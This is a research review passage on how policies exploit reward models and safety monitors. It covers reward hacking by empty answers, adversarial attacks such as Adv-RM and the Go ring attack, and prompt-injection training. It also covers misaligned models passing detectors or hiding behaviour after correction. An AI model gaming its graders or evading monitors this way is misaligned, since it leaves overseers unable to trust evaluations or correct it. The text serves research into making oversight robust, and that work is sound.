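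**Reinforcement learning.** Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using only the process reward model's score as the reward. With the small Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which received full marks from Qwen because it contains no error.

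The gradient search had failed against Qwen, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize. The search could only add tokens to a flawed solution, while reinforcement learning could replace the whole solution.

To see what the policy had learned from Skywork, the researchers rephrased its answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy was too low for it to have come mainly from correct solutions. AIME problems are probably too hard for such a small policy to get much better at solving them. The same reward models might do less harm with a policy that can solve some of the problems it is given.

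### Retraining and the price of a label

A search like these can also supply training data. Retraining on its results works as a loop:

1. Search for bad responses that the reward model scores highly.
2. Label each one as worse than some ordinary response to the same prompt.
3. Add these pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model.
4. Search again, against the retrained model.

Aouad and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this loop, because it assumes the pairs are chosen before anything is known about the rewards. They leave adaptive collection to future work. Labels for current failures could be worth more than the formula suggests.

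Online actor-critic training already runs a similar loop, using the rewards from new trials as labels. Collecting these labels takes no work beyond running the trials, and any noise in them averages out.

A reward model learns from judgments of responses, and averaging those judgments doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. Suppose 60% of people prefer a list to an equally good answer in prose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns to score the list ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 points higher. Asking more people only makes the estimate of this bonus more precise. If a policy exploits the bonus, the same people will tend to approve the result, so retraining on their judgments will leave the error in place.

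### A second reward model as the judge

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, run the loop without human labels. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from a second reward model, both on the same scale. The attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

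T is the average score that R₁ gives the starting model's responses, and the constant C is large enough to make the second case always worse. The researchers tried values of λ between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response with R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −3 gets a reward of 31, while one with R₁ = R₂ = 3 gets −27. The attacker is therefore rewarded mainly for finding responses that R₂ rates very poorly and R₁ still rates above average.

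Adv-RM keeps the attacks on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. It pairs each attack with an ordinary response that scores above average and labels the attack as worse. Each round adds about 1,000 such pairs and trains a new reward model from scratch.

The labels rely on disagreement indicating low quality, which it does only in extreme cases. In a test with a gold model, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacks. This may be one reason subtracting ensemble disagreement throughout training has had mixed results.

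The attack succeeded on every test prompt against a reward model trained on a gold model's preferences. Swapping words for synonyms succeeded on 19% of prompts, and training a policy for too long on 8%. Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models and had people and two language models judge the results. The table shows how often each judge counted the attack as successful.

| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
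|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest one gave them to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

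The second row of the table also shows how much a label can depend on the judge. People rated 83% of those attacks successful, but Llama 405B rated only 24% successful, perhaps because the attacks fooled it as well. Even by human judgment, roughly a fifth of the attacks on the two larger models failed, so labelling every attack as the worse response would mislabel some of the training data.

Retraining made reward models harder to exploit. In tests without a gold model, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. With a gold model, the highest quality reached during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacks' lack of variety. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with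 224 for ordinary training.

Adv-RM can't find errors that both reward models share, because the attacker receives a large penalty through R₂ for a response that both overrate. Such responses stay out of the training data, so retraining doesn't correct these errors.

### Edits with known labels

Some changes to a response can be assessed without a judge. Adding typos to a bad answer, or inserting a sentence from an unrelated article, shouldn't make it better than a good one. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses such changes to train reward models and two kinds of search-engine model. The training penalizes a model whenever it scores an altered text higher than the original.

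They compared several ways of training a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Each attack on a rejected response could edit it for up to 512 rounds, testing 256 candidates per round, and succeeded if the edited response outscored the preferred one. Inserting a sentence into a good response succeeded if it raised the score at all. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Training against | Typos and word edits | Swaps chosen by gradient | Swaps chosen by a language model | Inserted sentences |
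|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Typos and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Swaps chosen by gradient | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| All of these combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

The combined version also trained against small shifts in the network's internal representation of words. It was the most robust overall. Swaps chosen by a language model, which none of the training used, still succeeded 97% of the time, but they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49.

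Protection carried over even less in rerankers, the models that sort search results. Training against inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2% but raised the success rate of typos from 94.2% to 96.2%. Training against typos had the opposite effect.

Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter language models against the ordinary and the combined reward models. The policies trained with the combined version stayed closer to the starting model. On 1,774 prompts, another language model preferred their answers 46.3% to 42.6% under a weak KL penalty and 46.1% to 39.9% under a stronger one, with the rest tied. These gains are small and depend on a single AI judge. A reward model given stronger adversarial training did worse than the ordinary one on held-out comparisons but still produced better policies, so accuracy on ordinary comparisons was a poor guide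 to how well a reward model withstood optimization.

Known labels solve the judging problem only for failures a developer can describe in advance. They would not have caught Qwen's preference for empty answers, because that failure involved no edit to an existing solution.

### Whether the loop converges

Repeatedly searching for a reward model's failures and retraining on them would produce a reliable evaluator if every search found a remaining failure, every label was right, and retraining fixed each failure without creating others. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked. That could mean few failures remained, or that this attack couldn't find them.

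A better test is to train a new attacker against the finished model. *GARIP* (2026), a study of programs that learn games by playing themselves, measures robustness this way. In some games, plain self-play cycled, with each improvement reopening an old weakness. A slowly moving reference based on a running average helped in those games. In a game without such cycles, plain self-play was already the hardest to exploit. In the connection game Hex on an 11-by-11 board, no method was robust, and newly trained opponents won 89% to 96% of the time.

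Go provides a longer test of attack and defence, and its rules determine the winner, so every game can be labelled correctly without human judgement. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that was already far stronger than any human. The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo does not detect the danger to the group until it is too late. Against amateurs, the attacker loses. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

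*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already added positions from the attack to its training and later added positions from newer attacks. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained the defender against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the new defender. For the third, they built a program that used a vision transformer, in case the usual type of network was causing the weakness. The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. "Visits" is the number of positions the defender searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

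| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gives the attacker a "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring-shaped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring-shaped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring-shaped group, last attacker in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring-shaped group, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
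| Nine rounds | Ring-shaped group, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring-shaped group | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence worked against the attack it had trained on. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. In the nine-round experiment, each defender soon won over 95% of its games against the previous attacker when it could search 256 positions. Defenders also beat the attackers from earlier rounds, so training was not cycling back to old attacks. Instead, new attackers used variants of the same basic attack, which differed in the size and position of the ring or in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but the defenders seem to have learned each variant separately.

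The compute needed for the search limits how many versions a defender can be trained against. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender against them. Similarly, each attack in Adv-RM took 192 GPU-hours, while each retraining of the reward model took only 32. An outside attacker needs to find just one failure, and the separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the defender.

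The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more positions. Tseng and colleagues think that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, and they suggest more efficient ways of finding attacks. In the latest published version of the study, from April 2025, they still conclude that none of the three defences withstands an attacker that adapts to it.

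*GPT-Red* (2026) reports steadier progress on prompt injection, in which text that a language model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. Its attackers and defenders are language models that train against each other. The defenders' robustness on held-out tests rose almost continuously, and faster and further than when the attackers stayed fixed. Training against several defenders at once also made the attacks more varied, which addresses a weakness that Bukharin and colleagues found in their own data. However, held-out tests are a weaker challenge than a new attacker trained against the finished defender. It is also usually easier to check whether an injection worked than whether one answer is better than another.

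## Safety models as training targets

A safety model is a learned classifier or monitor that predicts whether an output or action is harmful. It might check a chatbot's answers for dangerous instructions, or an agent's commands for signs of sabotage. Like reward models, safety models make mistakes, and a policy can learn to produce the harmful outputs they miss. How much this matters depends on how developers use the safety model's predictions.

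### Training, filtering and observing

Developers can lower a policy's reward whenever the safety model flags an output, so that the verdicts shape the policy's weights. They can instead leave the policy unchanged and block flagged outputs, or let every output through and only record the flags.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful before training, and the safety model flags 95% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones. Harmful outputs receive 2 more reward points than harmless ones, perhaps because breaking a rule lets the model finish a task faster. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of a harmful output by e^(2/0.5) ≈ 55. The table shows the result for each use of the safety model. In the last row, the penalty for a flag is so large that the policy stops producing flagged outputs.

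| Use of the safety model | Harmful share of delivered outputs | Share of outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | 36% | 35% |
| Filtering | 2.7% | 35% |
| Training | 2.7% | 0% |

In this idealized calculation, filtering with the safety model and training on its verdicts deliver the same share of harmful outputs, because both remove whatever the model flags. But with a filter, developers get a clear warning that something has gone wrong, because flags rise from 3% before training to 35% afterwards. If they train on the verdicts instead, the flags disappear whether the policy has become harmless or still produces harmful outputs that the safety model misses.

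The results of real training may also be worse than calculated, because the calculation assumes that the safety model still misses only 5% of the harmful outputs the policy would otherwise favour. Training can lead the policy to new kinds of harmful output that the safety model misses more often.

Using a safety model as a filter can also put it under optimization pressure. If 65% of outputs pass, regenerating an answer until one passes adds little pressure, because no output becomes more than 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5 times as likely. Drawing 1,000 outputs and delivering the one with the lowest harm score is best-of-N sampling against the safety model, and it can make an output up to 1,000 times as likely. Users who reword a blocked request until it succeeds are also searching against the filter, and developers don't control that search.

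Observing puts no pressure on the safety model by itself, but developers usually act on what they observe.

### Keeping the runs that pass

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, points out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that developers can end up optimizing against a check whose score never enters the reward if they use it to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings. This resembles overfitting to a test set, where researchers try so many variations that good test scores no longer predict good performance.

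*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that selecting models with a misalignment check is still far safer than training on the check. In its example, only 10% of the developers' training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals they intended. 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the developers' test. The test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass while still misaligned.

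If developers add a penalty for failing the test, training will probably make the small change that turns a failing misaligned model into a passing one. The chance of alignment then stays near 10%. This is a guess about how training behaves and doesn't follow from the numbers.

Suppose they instead test each model only at the end, discard it if it fails, and start again with another method from the list. Aligned models that pass make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of runs, and misaligned models that pass make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many attempts it took to get one.

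Developers would need between five and six attempts on average, which would be extremely expensive for a large model, so they might prefer to adjust a failed model and test it again. The next table assumes that an adjustment has some probability of making a failing model pass but doesn't change whether it is aligned, and that developers discard any model that still fails.

| Chance that an adjustment produces a pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
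|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even occasional success at adjusting models removes much of the benefit, because most of the models that fail are misaligned.

Picking the highest-scoring model is also riskier than accepting the first one that passes. Suppose one run in 1,000 produces a misaligned model that outscores all the others because of an error in the test. Accepting the first model that passes selects such a model about 0.6% of the time, while taking the best of 100 runs selects one about 10% of the time.

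The example's numbers may be too optimistic. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. The methods might also succeed or fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with 20% of the methods working, or hard, with none working. The average is still 10%, but a passing model has only a 35% chance of being aligned, because in the hard case developers eventually accept a misaligned one. A long series of failures would be some evidence that they were in the hard case, since a pass takes about ten runs on average there and four in the easy case.

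A response, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects a sharp division between the two uses. Almost any training objective correlates somewhat with alignment, so developers always train on some proxies for it and reserve others for testing. Suppose training on one proxy raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, but also makes misaligned models better at passing the reserved test. If the misaligned models' pass rate rises from 10% to 20%, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises from 50% to 66%. If their pass rate rises to 60% instead, that chance falls to 39%. The right choice depends on how strongly the errors of the two proxies are correlated, which is as hard to establish here as it was for ensembles.

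Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that iterating against a detector, or even training against it, could help researchers study ways of removing misalignment. The more robust the detector, the more useful this would be. Sceptics reply that developers often couldn't tell whether a change had removed the misalignment or only the signal. Redwood Research also warns that a strong enough search for evidence might make any model look misaligned.

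### Vulnerable helpers

FAR.AI's main argument applies to safety models and to the other learned systems, which it calls helpers, used to train or check a powerful AI system. Most plans for aligning such a system use helpers, and a plan fails if the main system can exploit them. FAR.AI expected helpers to be exploitable because it knew of no learned system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack. It considered the attacks on Go programs especially strong evidence because the whole purpose of a Go program is to resist an opponent.

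The risk depends on the main system's incentive and its ability to exploit a helper. The incentive is strongest when the helper supplies the training signal. Ability depends on computing power and on knowledge of the helper, which can range from a rough idea of the tests to full access to its weights. The adversary doesn't have to be intelligent, since ordinary gradient descent may be enough. FAR.AI rated five approaches:

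| Approach | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, where an imitation model consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

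Imitation is relatively safe because training only matches the demonstrations, but this also limits performance to roughly human level. In amplification, the model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, though one bad answer could spread to others. An audit at the end of training gives the main system no chance for trial and error. A system that expected the audit and had long-term goals might still try to pass it dishonestly.

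These ratings are subjective, and so are FAR.AI's probabilities for when researchers will solve adversarial robustness: 20% before AI transforms society, 45% afterwards and 35% never. "Solved" here means that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so limited errors are acceptable. For example, suppose a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for arriving, 3 points for circling a block where someone has put misleading stickers on the road signs, and −10 for crashing. The car may waste time circling the block, but the error doesn't reward it for crashing.

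FAR.AI therefore put more hope in methods that tolerate vulnerable helpers than in making every helper robust. For example, developers could prevent the main system from querying an auditing tool, or use several tools that work in different ways, so that at least one might raise an alarm. As with ensembles, the second approach fails if the tools share a blind spot.

### Renewing the reward model

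One reply to FAR.AI is that no single reward model has to withstand unlimited optimization. Developers can collect new human judgments as the policy changes and keep retraining the reward model, so it only has to be accurate for responses similar to the current policy's. On this view, a lack of robustness raises the number of labels needed but doesn't make the method fail, and larger models have tended to need fewer labels.

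Huang and colleagues' bound shows why renewing the reward model with new labels each round could work. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.05 on the responses of the policy at the start of a round. If the round makes no response more than 16 times as likely, the reward model overstates scores by at most 0.05 × √16 = 0.2 on average. After ten such rounds, a response could be 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely as it was at the start, so the bound for a single reward model used throughout would be over 50,000, which is useless because scores can differ by at most 1. With renewal, the bound stays at 0.2 in every round, provided that the new labels bring the error back to 0.05 each time.

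Defenders of FAR.AI's argument doubt that developers can afford enough labels. If the reward model generalizes well from each correction, labeling costs may grow slowly. If people have to correct most exploits individually, costs could grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the reward model and train directly on human judgments. The Go programs that learned each variant of an attack separately are a discouraging precedent. Training today mostly brings out abilities that the model already has, and it may need many more labels once it has to teach abilities beyond those of any human demonstrator.

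The defenders and their critics also disagree about what happens before a correction arrives. The defenders worry that a policy rewarded for bad behaviour might respond to later corrections by hiding that behaviour instead of abandoning it. The critics expect a policy that exploits its reward model to produce mostly useless answers, which companies would notice early and have strong commercial reasons to fix.

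To reduce this risk, FAR.AI suggests that after correcting the reward model, developers return the policy to an earlier checkpoint and train it again. The new policy then keeps nothing that the old one learned from the exploit. A large difference between the two policies can also reveal an unnoticed exploit. This method requires more computation and makes slower progress for each new label.

Renewal also requires people to recognize bad responses. Scalable oversight is meant to help them, but it doesn't protect against a response that misleads both people and the AI that assists them.

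### Agents motivated by a grader

In all these cases, the training procedure or the developers search for high scores, and the policy need not have any goal involving the score. In a separate dispute, some alignment researchers argue that nobody should design agents whose own aim is a high score from a grader.

Suppose an agent chooses plans for making diamonds, and a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the agent cares only about that estimate, a plan that the grader wrongly rates highly serves its aim better than any plan the grader rates accurately. The agent therefore looks for the grader's errors on purpose, and a wider search makes the optimizer's curse worse. The agent doesn't have to tamper with physical equipment, because the grader can be a calculation inside its own planning.

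Proponents of this argument compare a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. The children behave alike at first, but as they grow cleverer, only the second has a reason to study the flaws in his mother's judgment. The same problem arises for goals as simple as planting flowers, so the proponents blame the design, in which an agent aims for a grader's approval, and not the complexity of human values. They accept that a perfectly robust grader could exist in principle, but one of them is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence.

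The argument against agents that seek high evaluations does not rule out training with a grader. A grader can reward an agent for reaching diamonds during training, and the agent may end up wanting diamonds, high grades or something else. The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who evaluates plans. Someone who considers five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one they expect to enjoy most still wants a good afternoon rather than a high estimate.

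A policy can also exploit a grader without wanting high grades. Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to give empty answers because training rewarded them, and we can explain this without assuming the policy had a goal. Avoiding agents motivated by grades would therefore not solve the training problem. Among the methods in earlier sections, best-of-N sampling and gradient guidance are closest to the disputed design, because they search for a high score every time the system acts.

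Critics object that planning is too useful to give up. They argue that no known safe method can replace the abilities of an agent that generates plans, predicts their results and picks the best, so researchers will have to make this kind of search safe. A comment on *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* adds that an agent with no behaviour to imitate and too little opportunity to learn by trial and error has no true reward signal, and can improve only by optimizing a learned one.

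The proponents answer that they oppose searching all possible plans for the highest grade, not planning itself. People usually consider two or three plans drawn from experience and habit, and a sensible agent could avoid plans that seem likely to fool its own judgment. But they admit they have no method for getting the benefits of search without its risks. Critics add that considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself, because whatever produced those plans may already have selected them for the wrong qualities.

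Another objection is that any capable search will come across ideas that fool the searcher. People don't examine every possible plan, yet they join cults and invent destructive ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as that society does, with similar risks. One proponent conceded that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had thought, but maintained that the agent's motive still matters. An agent that wants diamonds tries to avoid misjudging plans because it loses by doing so, whereas an agent that wants high grades gains from the grader's mistakes.

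Skeptics also doubt that giving an agent the right values is any easier than building a good grader. If trainers mistakenly reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them with all its abilities. This is just as bad for the developers as a grader that overrates pictures. Proponents reply that values can be somewhat wrong and still lead to good results, while a single overrated plan is enough to ruin an exhaustive search. The skeptics answer that a grader can be imperfect too, as long as the agent can't find and exploit its errors.

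### Evidence for each side

Two studies from 2026 support FAR.AI's concern about fixed evaluators. Tiwari and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues each trained policies whose scores rose while their accuracy fell. Neither group updated the evaluator during training, so their results don't test whether updating it helps. Other evidence on that question is mixed: retraining helped Bukharin and colleagues' reward models and GPT-Red's defenders, but new attackers kept beating the retrained Go programs.

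A more direct test would be to count the new labels needed to keep a reward model's error constant on the current policy's responses during a long training run. If the number stays level or falls as models grow, that would greatly strengthen the case for renewal. If it rises steeply, or if newly trained attackers succeed as easily after many rounds as after a few, that would support FAR.AI's argument.

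To compare training with selection, researchers could take models with deliberately introduced faults and several methods of detecting them. They would train one group of models against a single detector, and in another group use that detector only to choose which runs to keep. They would then measure how often the bad behaviour still occurs in each group and how well the other detectors find it. If training removes the behaviour and the other detectors still work, there is little reason to keep the detector out of training. If the detector stops flagging the behaviour but the behaviour remains, developers should not use that detector in training.

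The dispute about graders is harder to test. Researchers could build two agents with equal planning ability, one that picks the plan with the highest grade and one trained to pursue the outcome itself, then increase the number of plans each considers. The proponents predict that the first agent's results will deteriorate much sooner. If both deteriorate at a similar rate, the critics are right that errors in learned values do as much damage as errors in a grader. The researchers would also need to confirm what the second agent is pursuing, because an agent that pursues diamonds and one that pursues high grades behave alike until one of them finds an error worth exploiting.
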